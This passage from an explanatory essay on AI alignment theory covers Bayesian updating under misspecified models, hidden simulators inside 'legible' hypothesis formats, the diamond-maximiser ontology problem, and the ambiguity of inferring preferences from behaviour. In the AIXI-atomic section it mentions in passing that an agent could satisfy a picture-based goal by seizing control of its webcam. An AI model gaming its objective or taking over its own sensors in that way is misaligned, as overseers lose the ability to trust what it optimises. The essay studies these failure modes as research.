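The formula assumes a steady excess loss rate, but Anna's mornings aren't independent of one another, and every hypothesis about her may be wrong. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) studies this situation. Its main assumption is that each hypothesis has a long-run average log loss relative to the true process. Under further conditions, the posterior weight of a hypothesis then shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to the gap between its average loss and the lowest available. With two hypotheses, this gap is the excess loss rate r. Shalizi compares updating to natural selection, with hypotheses as replicators and likelihood as their fitness.

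Shalizi could not guarantee this convergence through conditions on the prior alone, because the prior also has to suit the process that generates the data. Otherwise it may put too much weight on hypotheses that are poor in the long run but whose flaws take a very long time to appear. The calculation for one legible model and one simulator is therefore more reliable than a claim about where all the weight in an infinite mixture will go.

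The excess loss rate must also stay above zero. If some setting of the legible model matches the process, the model still loses bits while it learns that setting, but van Erven and colleagues note that this total usually grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n. With a total of 50 log₂ n bits, for example, the legible model would fall 10^9 bits behind only when n reached 2^20,000,000. In practice, a simulator with a billion-bit handicap can overtake the legible model only if the legible model is misspecified.

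Log loss can be high even when excess loss is low, because some error is random. If Anna tosses a coin on cloudy mornings to decide whether to take her umbrella, a model that gives the umbrella a probability of one half loses a full bit each time, but no rival can do better on average. When the legible model's probabilities are the true ones, the simulator can beat it only by luck. What van Erven and colleagues call the no-hypercompression inequality limits the chance of this. If data come from a distribution P, the probability that a rival Q beats P by k bits or more after n observations is at most 2^−k.

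The proof uses the ratio of Q's probability for the data to P's. Under P, this ratio averages at most one, because weighting it by P's probabilities and summing gives a sum of Q's probabilities, which total at most one. Since the ratio is also never negative, it reaches 2^k with probability at most 2^−k. In the example, the simulator must lead by 999,990,000 bits to overtake the legible model, so the probability that it has done so at any given time is at most 2^−999,990,000.

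"Random" here means unpredictable from the available inputs. Even if Anna's brain is deterministic, a simulator that receives only the date and the look of the sky can't predict a choice that depends on how she slept.

The inequality also shows that a Bayesian mixture can be badly wrong about how well it will predict compared with another method. In the Wilde experiment, the switching method beat the ordinary mixture by about 40,000 bits, and the ordinary mixture had given this event a probability of at most 2^−40,000. Some Bayesians told van Erven and colleagues that the remedy was simply to find better models and priors, and the researchers replied that people have to work with wrong models all the time. A designer who treats the prior on legible parts as a sincere belief is in a similar position, because that belief gives a large override almost no probability in advance.

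Eighty years of mornings provide about 29,000 observations. At 0.01 bit each, the legible model's total excess loss is about 290 bits. A rival with this predictive advantage still has a worse total score if it is more than 290 bits longer than the legible model. The simulator's extra length exceeds that limit by a factor of more than three million, but a 30-bit correction for Tuesdays is well within it and could still be added. Limited data can therefore rule out a detailed simulation of Anna without ensuring that "chance of rain" keeps its meaning.

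If the designer restricts the model class so that no setting amounts to a simulation, the simulator's weight is zero and stays zero. Whether a given set of parts really excludes a simulation depends on what those parts can compute. When they do exclude it, the weight tends to collect on the least bad of the permitted settings, and the model keeps its prescribed structure.

The labels can still be wrong. In an example from Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, a model infers consumers' utilities for drinks from what they buy, but its data do not include the temperature, and people prefer cold drinks on warm days. The fitted model may attribute the preference to another variable that varies with temperature, become less certain about the utilities, or move them closer together so that chance can explain more of the choices. In each case, the variable called "utility"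 includes some of the weather's effect.

More data of the same kind would not fix this. Steinhardt compares it to fitting a straight line to a curve, where the best line depends on which part of the curve the data cover. He suggests judging a model by its predictions across many situations that could have occurred, including ones in which somebody intervenes. But he admits it isn't clear how to train a model this way, because we usually don't observe those situations.

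### A dispute about lossy patterns

Most records of the world mix patterns people care about with details nobody could have predicted. Participants in a LessWrong discussion disagreed about what Solomonoff induction does with such data.

One participant argued that Solomonoff induction overfits. Given footage from a digital camera, it considers only programs that reproduce every past frame exactly, including the noise. Successful scientific theories fit past data only approximately, trading some fit for simplicity. The participant compared Solomonoff induction to PNG, an image format that preserves every pixel and so compresses noisy photographs badly. JPEG discards some detail and produces much smaller files that still look good. Even in a deterministic universe, the noise might remain unpredictable without information about where in the universe the camera is.

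Another participant replied that a program can reproduce data exactly and still compress the pattern in it. The program can state the pattern compactly and then list the random details bit by bit, which makes it shorter than a program that lists everything. The random details take the same number of bits in both programs, so they don't affect the comparison.

The critic did not see how this answered the objection. Two theories can both be strictly false while one is a much better approximation. A method that requires exactness might then rank a worse theory with a lot of invented precision above a better approximation, since the worse theory at least has a chance of being exactly true.

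A commenter later replied that larger errors take more bits to describe, so closer predictions do count in a hypothesis's favor. Suppose that one hypothesis is 100 bits longer than another but its predictions are 5% closer to the true values. Describing its errors then takes about 0.07 fewer bits per sample (log₂ 1.05). The two hypotheses are equally probable after about 1,430 samples, and after another 95 the more accurate one is about 100 times as probable.

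The replies to the critic are right about prediction. A lossy pattern combined with suitable probabilities for the noise is a hypothesis in the mixture. By the dominance bound, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that hypothesis's by at most a fixed number of bits. A hypothesis with invented precision gets less weight, because the extra digits lengthen its program and confident wrong predictions have a high log loss.

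But this doesn't show that the mixture favours *useful* patterns. Another comment gave the example of a gun. A program that predicts every possible observation of a gun would cover what happens when somebody stuffs a banana into the barrel and fires. Someone with little memory would do better to remember that guns can kill. Solomonoff induction has unlimited memory, so it doesn't have to choose. It keeps a simple pattern when the remaining details are unpredictable, but it adds any predictable detail that saves more bits in encoding the data than it takes to specify, whether or not that detail is useful.

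### Whether accuracy implies illegibility

The argument so far supports a shift towards accuracy. Steiner also infers that a highly accurate hypothesis will be illegible. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, offers some support for this by treating a function as interpretable when its Kolmogorov complexity is below a threshold. Under Rao's Complexity Gap Theorem, any explanation substantially simpler than a model must differ from it on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the explanation's short program would also compute the model, so the model could not have been that complex.

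The theorem does imply that if a simulator's shortest program has 10^9 bits, no 10^4-bit model can match it in every case, but this would hold even if the two differed on only one input. Rao's counting argument shows that for a random yes-or-no function, any explanation shorter than about 18% of the full table gets at least a quarter of the inputs wrong. Rao claims the same for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, but a program that stores 60% of a large table and guesses the rest is wrong on only about 20% of inputs. A person's behaviour is much more regular than a random table, and Rao also finds that explanations can be much simpler if they only have to be accurate in one region.

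The larger difficulty is that Kolmogorov complexity is defined for a function, not for a particular program that computes it. A legible program with parts for "beliefs" and "preferences" therefore gets the same score as a scrambled program with the same outputs. Length is also a poor guide to what people can read, since a railway timetable may run to hundreds of pages and anyone can still look up a train in it.

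In an example from Shalizi's paper, accuracy and legibility increase together. A source produces ones in blocks of even length, separated by blocks of zeros of any length. The available hypotheses are tables that predict the next symbol from a fixed number of previous symbols. No such table always captures whether the length of a long run of ones is even or odd so far. The best table using one previous symbol loses about 0.21 bit per symbol more than the true source would, and the best using two loses about 0.13 more. Longer tables are more accurate, but the number of entries doubles with each extra symbol, and none is exactly right.

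A machine with two states describes the source exactly. In the first state, it tosses a fair coin. On heads it prints 0 and stays in that state, and on tails it prints 1 and moves to the second state, where it always prints another 1 and returns to the first. A universal mixture includes this machine, though Shalizi's example does not. Given enough data, the machine would gain more weight than any of the tables, and it is much easier to understand than a table with thousands of entries.

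Whether something similar happens with Anna depends on what the legible model missed. A more accurate hypothesis could be readable if the model missed the colleague who borrows her umbrella, but it may well be opaque if the rest of her behaviour depends on fine details of her brain. The dominance bound and the crossover formula apply in both cases, so the inference in Steiner's "therefore" requires separate evidence about people.

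### The legible model plus corrections

The more accurate hypothesis can also include the legible model, followed by a list of corrections that turn the model's predictions into the simulator's. This program is longer than the legible model only by the length of the corrections, so the relevant quantity is the number of bits needed to describe the simulator to someone who already has the legible model.

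In the running example, whether the corrections can reuse the legible model makes almost no difference to when the crossover happens. If no program shorter than 10^9 bits makes the simulator's predictions, a 10^4-bit model can shorten the corrections by at most 10^4 bits, so they still need at least 999,990,000 bits. If the legible model doesn't help at all, they need about 10^9 bits, because they have to contain the whole simulator. The crossover is close to 10^11 observations in both cases.

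The coding affects whether the legible model remains in the winning program. If a standalone simulator and a corrected legible model make the same predictions, the ratio of their weights never changes. If the legible model contributes nothing, the program that includes it is 10,000 bits longer and has only 2^−10,000 times the weight of the standalone version. If the corrections build on the legible model, the two programs may have similar lengths, and the corrected version can keep a substantial share of the weight. The designer can increase that share by choosing a machine on which "legible model plus corrections" takes fewer bits to encode than a simulation written from scratch.

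This keeps the legible model in the program as a rough summary. A model that loses only 0.01 bit per morning compared with the simulator still describes most mornings well. But the legible model no longer determines the predictions. Its "preferences" part may favour leaving the umbrella at home while the corrections reverse the answer. Someone who reads only the legible part would learn what a simpler model would have predicted. To find out why the full program disagrees, they would have to look through corrections 100,000 times as long.

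The arrangement also doesn't guarantee that the legible parts keep their intended meaning. A separate rule for Tuesdays would preserve the meaning of "chance of rain". But if raising the "chance of rain" on Tuesdays gives the same predictions in fewer bits, that version keeps more weight, even though the label is no longer accurate. A designer who wants the separate rule to have more weight has to make it take fewer bits to encode.

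Young points out that Solomonoff induction evaluates programs only by their outputs, so it does not account for parts that programs share. He suggests that practical approximations might break computations into reusable modules, or combine what similar programs have in common and model their differences separately. Such a method could store a legible model once and attach many sets of corrections to it. But its shared modules would be the ones that saved the most effort, and people might not understand those either.

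## How a simulator can be built inside the prescribed structure

So far, the designer has only penalized opaque hypotheses. A stricter designer could forbid them and accept only hypotheses written in a legible format, such as an arrangement of atoms or a network of causes. But if the format can express any computation, a permitted hypothesis can contain a computer that simulates a forbidden one.

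### Formats that can compute anything

A system is Turing-complete if it can serve as a universal machine, given enough time and memory. Kun (2011), in *Additional Patterns*, counts arithmetic and the work of a web browser among the things such a system can do. The Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells, is Turing-complete with only two rules. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Everything else depends on the starting pattern, and the rules alone give little reason to suspect that the grid could hold a computer.

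Kun also notes that a system can't be Turing-complete if all its computations are certain to stop. The programs in such a system can be numbered, so we can define a procedure that takes a number n, runs program n on the input n, and adds one to the answer. This procedure always stops, but for every n it gives a different answer from program n on the input n, so it isn't one of the programs in the system. A format in which every hypothesis is certain to stop must therefore leave out some computations that also stop.

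### A universe of classical atoms

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* uses the example of an agent that tries to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, a goal that looks easy to define. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent has unlimited computing power and resembles AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent.

AIXI's hypotheses are unsuitable because they are arbitrary programs that predict sensory input. Even if one held an atomically detailed model of the world, nobody would know where in its memory to look for diamonds. Asking for pictures of diamonds would not help, since the agent could satisfy that goal by taking control of its webcam.

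A variant called AIXI-atomic requires every hypothesis to be a universe of classical atoms, as physicists imagined them before nuclear physics, written in a fixed format. Each atom is an entry with a type number, 6 for carbon, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. A short function can then go through any future the agent considers and count the type-6 entries whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 entries. The agent otherwise works like AIXI, but it takes the action with the most expected diamond instead of the most expected reward.

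Arbital makes two generous assumptions. The first is that the simulated universes have extra rules that reproduce everything the programmers had observed, since classical physics gets some familiar phenomena wrong, such as the light from hot objects. The second is that the agent has a bridging law, a rule that translates the state of a simulated universe into predicted webcam data.

The agent runs in the real universe and sees the results of quantum experiments. No hypothesis in its format describes what is happening. According to Arbital, the simplest atomic universe that fits the data contains an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates nuclear and quantum physics and controls what reaches the agent's webcam.

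Classical bodies can compute by colliding. In 1982 Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli described how to build logic gates from idealised billiard balls, where a ball on a given path means 1 and an empty path means 0. Two paths cross so that balls arriving on both at the same time collide. A ball leaves along a deflected path only if both arrived, so that path carries the logical AND of the inputs. With fixed reflectors to steer the balls, enough of these crossings make a computer.

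Suppose this computer and its program take 10 million more bits to describe than an ordinary atomic universe, and the ordinary universe loses two extra bits on every quantum measurement. By the crossover formula, the universe with the computer has the greater weight after 5 million measurements.

The extra 10 million bits have the same effect as the interpreter in the invariance theorem. A universe of atoms that can host a computer works as a universal machine, with the starting arrangement of atoms as its program. The designer meant to exclude quantum simulations, but the prescribed structure only makes them longer by a fixed amount.

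This assumes that an arrangement counts as simple when a short program can generate it, so repetitive hardware is simple however large it is. A designer could instead count every atom separately, and the computer's complexity would then grow with its size. But the ordinary universe would also count as more complex, since its description has to list the atoms of at least a whole planet.

The counting function still runs as written, counting bonded type-6 atoms in the outer universe, where the computer is. The model represents the diamonds in a real ring only as numbers in that computer's memory, so the function ignores them. The agent would try to increase the amount of diamond in an outer universe that doesn't exist, and Arbital says it isn't obvious what behaviour would result.

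Arbital compares AIXI-atomic to an agent that believes in universes made of quarks but gives all of them the same utility. Such universes add the same amount to every action's expected utility, so they can't affect which action is best. An agent that rules them out in its prior behaves the same way.

A sensible agent that learned nuclear physics would decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and reports no known candidate formula for it. A formula would also have to settle cases that could not arise under the old definition. For example, a carbon-14 atom forms the same bonds as a carbon-12 atom but has two more neutrons, which the atomic format does not include.

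### A computer in the starting conditions

AIXI-atomic fails because its physics is wrong. A thought experiment from a LessWrong post starts with physics that is nearly right. The designer writes quantum chemistry software, which calculates how molecules change over time. The search can vary only the initial state and the bridging law, and the bridging law must stay the same at every time step. No observations enter while the simulation runs, so the initial state must contain all the information needed to predict them. Because the designer wrote the software, they should be able to read the state at any moment and find the diamonds in it.

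The post concedes that a naive search would be uncomputable, that the software ignores gravity and makes approximation errors, and that the simulation would have to cover at least the whole Earth. But even with unlimited computing power, the state might not mean what the designer intended.

Matter can form computers, so software that simulates matter can simulate a computer. An initial state can therefore contain a computer in place of the Earth, with a bridging law that reads predictions from the computer's memory. This computer could run a better approximation to physics than the software simulating it. It could also simulate unimportant matter coarsely, whereas the software, used as intended, has to simulate every particle in the same detail. A finite simulation would provide a great deal of memory, though not the unlimited amount that Turing-completeness strictly requires.

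If the software were exact, the computer could not be more accurate than the intended initial state, but it might still have a shorter description. The intended initial state has to specify the position of every molecule on Earth, including those that never affect an observation, and the computer can leave those out. A Bayesian mixture largely removes this advantage because it adds up the weights of all the initial states that differ only in unobserved details. The advantage remains in a search for the single best initial state, which weighs each state separately.

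The designer also has to restrict the bridging law. If it could be any program, it could make the predictions by itself and use the chemistry only as a clock.

One could try to forbid initial states that contain computers, but would first have to define what counts as a computer. The post predicts that the intended meaning would still be lost, because only a small fraction of the combinations of initial state and bridging law use the software as intended. This argument relies on the number of hypotheses and ignores their weights. A few short hypotheses can outweigh a huge number of long ones, so the prediction also requires some unintended use to be short enough, or accurate enough, to beat the intended one.

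Another LessWrong proposal describes the world with functions of limited size, each of which generates examples of one concept. A function for oak leaves might produce an average leaf when it gets no input, and more unusual leaves as the input gets longer. Functions may call simpler ones below them in a hierarchy, but the code each function adds must stay under a fixed limit, so no single function can contain a simulation of everything. Its author argues that people have a similar limit, and understand how an aeroplane flies only through intermediate ideas such as lift.

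The same author explains that this fails because one of the functions can be an interpreter, and its input, which has no length limit, can be a program. If the size limit on functions is too low for an interpreter to fit in one, several functions that call one another may still form an interpreter. Limiting the length of inputs as well would keep the program out, but the format could then no longer describe some real objects, which are too irregular to break into small parts.

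### Transparent priors

Arbital suggests looking for a format for hypotheses that is general but still readable. Under this "transparent prior", the permitted hypotheses could account for any computable sequence of observations, but not every program would count as a hypothesis.

The paper uses dynamic Bayesian networks as its example, which it describes as unrealistic. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects, and each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on its direct causes. A dynamic network repeats the diagram at every time step and adds arrows from one step to the next. With such a network, a designer can ask what caused a picture of a diamond, a question that is not well defined for an arbitrary program.

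A richer language might also include objects and a hierarchy of categories. The designer would hope that the hypothesis that best predicts the data already has diamond as a category, perhaps number 803,844 in a list the designer knows how to find. To pick out the right category, the designer could look for the common cause of many labelled pictures, or for a category that fits a structural description, such as things of one type that each bond to four others of the same type in a tetrahedron. If several categories matched, Arbital proposes that the system ask its programmers which one they meant.

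Arbital acknowledges that the network may have no natural way to represent the environment except by simulating another program that represents it. Arbital also states the belief, without citing a proof, that dynamic Bayesian networks can represent any Turing machine with bounded memory. Such a network has one variable for each memory cell and a few more for the processor's state and position. Each variable depends on a handful of variables at the previous step, and every probability is zero or one. The network can then run any program that fits in the memory.

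All the arrows in this network accurately describe the computer. But the direct cause of the picture is now the contents of a few memory cells, which were caused by the contents of other cells a moment earlier. Someone who followed the arrows backwards would never reach a variable that stood for a diamond, even if the program were simulating one in complete detail.

People can read the causes in even a small network only if they know what its variables stand for. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* uses a standard example in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The calculations don't use the variables' names, so the same diagram could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's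 work. If the names were replaced with random strings, the model would have the same content but look much harder to interpret.

The structure does rule out some systems. In the sprinkler network, once we know whether the pavement is wet, learning that it rained doesn't help us predict whether it is slippery, and data could contradict this. But the diagram fits both of these examples, so we can't tell from it which one it describes.

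One commenter thought the title too strong. If a probabilistic model solves a problem with five unlabelled parameters and a neural network needs 5,000, the probabilistic model is easier to interpret. But if the first needs a trillion parameters and the second a quadrillion, neither would be readable. Another participant argued that a large Bayesian network at least constrains how the system reaches its outputs, which leaves less room for dangerous computations and less to inspect. That advantage shrinks if the network is large enough to run arbitrary programs.

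### What a structure can guarantee

A structure guarantees a property only if every setting of its parameters has that property. Convolutional neural networks, which are widely used for images, come close to guaranteeing that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position. For example, the filter (−1, 1) subtracts each number from the one to its right, so it turns the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 into 0 1 0 −1 0. If the pattern moves one place to the right, giving 0 0 0 1 1 0, the output also moves one place to the right, giving 0 0 1 0 −1.

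Whatever values training gives the convolutional layer's two weights, its output will move with the input. A layer with a separate weight for every pair of input and output would have 30 weights here, and could respond to the same pattern differently in different places. Complete convolutional networks depart slightly from this symmetry between input and output at the edges of an image and where they reduce its resolution.

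The layer guarantees a relation between inputs and outputs, but it does not ensure that a particular filter detects edges or faces, so it guarantees less than a label implies. A mathematician can define a shift of the input exactly, but nobody has a comparable definition of what Anna believes about the weather.

The designer of Anna's model could still use this method on the Tuesday umbrella. If the "world model" receives the look of the sky and the month, but not the day of the week, no setting can make the "chance of rain" higher just because it is Tuesday. If the "preferences" don't receive the day either, the model keeps losing one bit every Tuesday, or about 52 bits a year. If the "preferences" do receive the day, training can store the habit in them as a dislike of getting wet that becomes stronger once a week, and then the "preferences" label is wrong instead of the "chance of rain"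 label.

The restriction can also exclude the correct model. If Anna really did believe that Tuesdays were wet, that belief would belong in the "world model", but the designer has made it impossible to record there. A narrower format guarantees more about its parts but can represent fewer people correctly.

A model can contain a simulator even if it isn't Turing-complete. A network without loops always finishes after a fixed number of steps, so it can't run every program. But Anna makes only one umbrella decision each morning, and a large enough network of this kind could simulate the few minutes before it in detail. The designer therefore has to exclude the particular computations that would invalidate the labels, which requires knowing what they are.

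Parts can lose their intended meaning even when they are far too simple to contain a computer. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced long short-term memory, a neural network with memory cells meant to carry information across many time steps. They warned that early in training, a network can often reduce its error without storing information over time, so it tends to "abuse" the memory cells as biases, which are constants added to a sum. Two cells may also store the same information.

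Hochreiter and Schmidhuber suggested adding memory cells only when the error stopped falling, or setting the cells' output gates almost closed at the start so that training would bring different cells into use at different times. In 2014 Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues proposed a simpler unit that drops about half of long short-term memory's mechanisms and seems to work about as well. Long short-term memory may therefore work for reasons other than the ones its inventors gave. In transformers, the design behind current language models, parts of the attention layers have names such as "key" and "query", but designers hardly expect those parts to do what their names suggest after training.

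### Whether the problem comes from hard-coding

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in comments on Arbital's page that the difficulty arises only for someone who writes a goal directly into a fixed description of the world. A system could instead learn from its perceptions what a word such as "programmer" refers to, and use the same mechanism to work out what the word refers to after its beliefs about physics change. More likely, he thought, its beliefs about programmers would adjust automatically along with its beliefs about physics, and would even help shape its beliefs about physics.

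Six months and several discussions later, Christiano still thought the concern was serious, and added that the philosopher Nick Bostrom seemed to have reached it independently. He called the problem an artefact of the diamond example. Because diamond is so easy to define, people are tempted to write down a model of the world and point to the diamond in it. He wrote that everyone agreed this was a dead end for realistic goals, and that it was almost as obviously a dead end for diamonds. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the theory of AI alignment, gave him a subtler justification when he pressed them, but he knew of no published version. He accepted, though, that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a genuine problem.

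Much of this is compatible with Arbital's account, which presents the problem as another reason not to hard-code a utility function. The objection agrees with that account about a hand-designed model of a person, because its designer does write the parts in advance. The thought experiments show that a prescribed format can lose its meaning even when every hypothesis obeys it, and Christiano does not dispute that.

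His alternative still has to connect a word to a thing in the world and not just to its appearance. Labelled photographs of diamonds are caused partly by diamonds, but also by cameras, lighting and the person who chose what to photograph. A system that learned the word from such photographs might apply it to any of these causes, or also to glass imitations that look the same. The problem could also arise without any new physics. According to Arbital, an agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered what lies beneath quarks. A method that reads the agent's internal representation would have to cope with each such change.

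In a related discussion, a researcher who had been working on the problem argued that solving even an easy version would be useful for a system with concrete physical tasks, which would not need to learn human values. The researcher later moved towards methods that avoid the problem by using an AI's predictions without reading its internal representation.

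## Models of people: preferences, planning and mistakes

A model can predict Anna's behavior as well as any other model and still have the wrong labels on its parts. When a model splits a person into preferences and a way of acting on them, many different combinations of the two make the same predictions, so the part called "preferences" can contain almost anything.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring what people want by observing what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores every action in every situation, and looks for a good policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation. The inverse problem starts with a person's policy, or a sample of their actions, and looks for the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed it in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026),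 they argued that a reward function often describes behaviour much more compactly than a policy.

People make mistakes, so the model also needs a part that turns rewards into actions, including mistaken ones. Mindermann and Armstrong call this part the planner in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). It contains all of a person's skill, biases and errors. In Anna's case, it includes her beliefs about the weather.

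### One choice and three explanations

One rainy morning, Anna goes out and leaves her umbrella at home. Each row of this table explains her choice.

| Planner | Reward for leaving it | Reward for taking it |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Leaves the umbrella whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

All three explanations predict the choice with certainty, so their log loss is zero. But they have different implications for a neighbour who wants to help. If Anna picks the highest reward, the neighbour should let her go. If she picks the lowest, the neighbour should run after her with the umbrella. If all her rewards are zero, it makes no difference. Anna's friends would probably say that she hates getting wet and was in a hurry, so, as the second row implies, she'd have been glad of the umbrella that morning.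 But applied to the rest of her life, the second row implies that she always does what she least wants.

Mindermann and Armstrong show that different pairs of a planner and a reward function can produce any given policy. One can give a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, reverse the signs of both the reward and the planner, or put the whole policy into the planner. In the last case the planner ignores rewards and fits any reward function, so behaviour can't rule out any reward function unless we assume something about the planner. More observations would not help, because the result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

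Other ambiguities about rewards are less serious. For example, doubling every reward changes no choices. If the person is rational, watching them in different environments can resolve much of the remaining ambiguity. The 2026 review cites a proof that, with enough variety, an inferred reward will carry over to new environments even if the data don't fully determine it. Variety need not help when the planner is unknown, because the planner can differ between environments.

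The ambiguity matters most when an assistant acts on Anna's behalf. The assistant's regret is the reward it misses by not following the best policy. Mindermann and Armstrong apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half the worst possible regret under some reward function it can't rule out.

### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

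A Solomonoff prior would favour the planner and reward with the shortest joint description, but this may not help. Given any pair that reproduces Anna's behaviour, including the one her friends would endorse, a short program can run the planner on the reward to get her policy, turn that policy into a planner that ignores rewards, and attach a reward of zero. These steps add at most a fixed number of bits, c, so the pair in which Anna wants nothing is at most c bits longer than the shortest pair that fits. The same argument covers the other two constructions.

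Reversing the signs of the intended reward and planner also changes the length by at most c bits. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that simplicity can't distinguish a reasonable account of what someone wants from its opposite, which is a little too strong for a Bayesian who takes the weights literally. If c is 20 bits, one of the two could have a million times the weight of the other, and the version without the extra minus signs may well be shorter. But the theorem doesn't establish which version is shorter, and the answer can depend on the universal machine. Since both versions predict the same behaviour, no data will change the ratio of their weights.

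Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that the intended pair is longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in every situation. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers influence how much they will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices were rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The intended pair would have to include judgements like these, which behaviour alone doesn't seem to determine.

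A critic objected that a complicated description can still be the shortest one. Every degenerate pair includes Anna's policy in some form, and the shortest program for that policy might run the intended planner on the intended reward. If so, the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer than the intended pair. The critic compared this to physics. Physical laws and starting conditions also imply what would have happened in other circumstances, so they contain more information than the history of the world, yet they may be the shortest way to generate it.

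The objection shows that the conjecture is unproved. But a designer who relied on simplicity would need the shortest program for Anna's behaviour to be organised the way her friends talk about her reasons and mistakes, as the critic suggests it might be. Nobody has found a simple method for deriving such an account from behaviour.

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else has made a mistake. A couple of extra bits would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but slight variations on them would remain. A designer who kept adding bits to exclude those variations would end up writing most of the intended pair by hand.

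### Unlimited data

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano sets aside the practical obstacles by assuming unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He considers even this version of the problem wide open.

Preferring the more accurate model does not help here, because the table is already perfectly accurate. A system that acted on the table would do exactly what the person would do, including their mistakes. To do better than the person, it needs an error model that specifies which of their actions to treat as mistakes. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair".

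Most error models Christiano knew of were very simple. They added random noise to the observations, or assumed that people choose at random but favour better options. Such models can be good enough for driving from one place to another, but he doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. He expects that describing all the ways people fall short of rationality would be about as hard as fully describing their behaviour. If we ask instead what the human brain is optimising, the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which is not what we wanted to learn.

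Anna might lend her umbrella every Tuesday because she likes her colleague, or because she can't bring herself to refuse. The table contains her answers to any question about her reasons, but we would still have to decide how much to believe them.

### Fitting a wrong model of a person

In practice, the data are limited and the model of the person is wrong in some way. Steinhardt and Evans describe how inverse reinforcement learning can go wrong when the model is wrong about which actions a person could take, what they knew or what they were planning. Suppose someone walks to a café that has already closed. If the model assumes they knew it was closed, it will infer that they wanted a walk and not a drink.

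In a simulated example, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it until the last one. Steinhardt and Evans fitted two models to her choices. The first assumed that she was rational apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally did it, the model's estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because the model now explained the whole sequence as noise. The second model allowed for Alice giving too much weight to immediate costs, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

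The right explanation may also have a worse log loss. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work is right on 99 days out of 100. If it gives boring work a probability of 99% each day, its total log loss is about 8 bits. A model with exactly the right goal would have no log loss, but if describing the goal took 500 extra bits, it would need about 62 such projects, or 17 years of data, to make up for them. If the model had the goal slightly wrong, so that it gave its predictions a probability of 98% each day and was wrong on two days per project, it would lose about 14 bits per project and never make up the difference.

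One objection is that a model with the right goal would also predict details better, such as which books a student reads before an exam. Steinhardt and Evans consider this reasonable but point out that similar expectations have failed before. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, yet the language models that best predicted the next word mostly did not use them.

In Steinhardt and Evans's last example, better predictions would still not be enough to learn a person's values. Bob, a long-term smoker, would keep smoking even if an effective treatment were available. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour well across many imagined situations, but most people who know about addiction would hesitate to accept it. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that predicting actions is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning values. They mention that choices people make after a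 lot of reflection may be closer to what they value. An algorithm that used this idea would have to predict reflective choices in particular, and somebody would have to specify what counts as reflection.

### When a better model of people gives better rewards

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how wrong inferred rewards can be when the model of human error is slightly inaccurate.

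In the worst case, a small error in the model of a person can make the inferred reward badly wrong. For any problem with a continuous range of actions and any set of observations, it is possible to construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but for whom this happens. The construction is contrived, because it changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. In one example, people with certain rewards are a billion times more inclined than the model assumes to choose actions in a tiny window around the single observed action.

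Hong and colleagues then give two conditions that rule this out. First, exactly one setting of the reward must fit the data best under the true model of the person. Second, the log of each action's probability, as a function of the reward's parameters, must curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. This c is a measure of curvature and has nothing to do with the c bits above. Roughly, the second condition means that a change in reward can't make an action less attractive and then more attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because the reward for chocolate goes up. Under these conditions,

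expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D measures how far the assumed policy is from the person's real one when both use the true reward. D is an excess loss rate, measured with natural logarithms.

When there is plenty of data, the bound follows from comparing losses per observation. Given the true reward, the assumed model loses D more than the real policy would, and fitting the reward can recover at most D. Because of the curvature, a true reward at distance d from the best-fitting one fits worse by at least (c/2)d². So (c/2)d² can't exceed D, and rearranging gives the bound. With c = 1 and an excess loss rate of 0.01 bit, the error is at most about 0.12. With c = 0.01, the limit is about 1.2, which doesn't constrain a parameter that lies between 0 and 1.

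In this setting, improving the model of human error protects the meaning of "preferences". However, D compares the two policies *at the true reward*, which the designer doesn't know, so a low log loss after fitting is not evidence that D is small. In the umbrella model, fitting can remove the Tuesday loss by distorting Anna's preferences, which is the error the bound is meant to limit.

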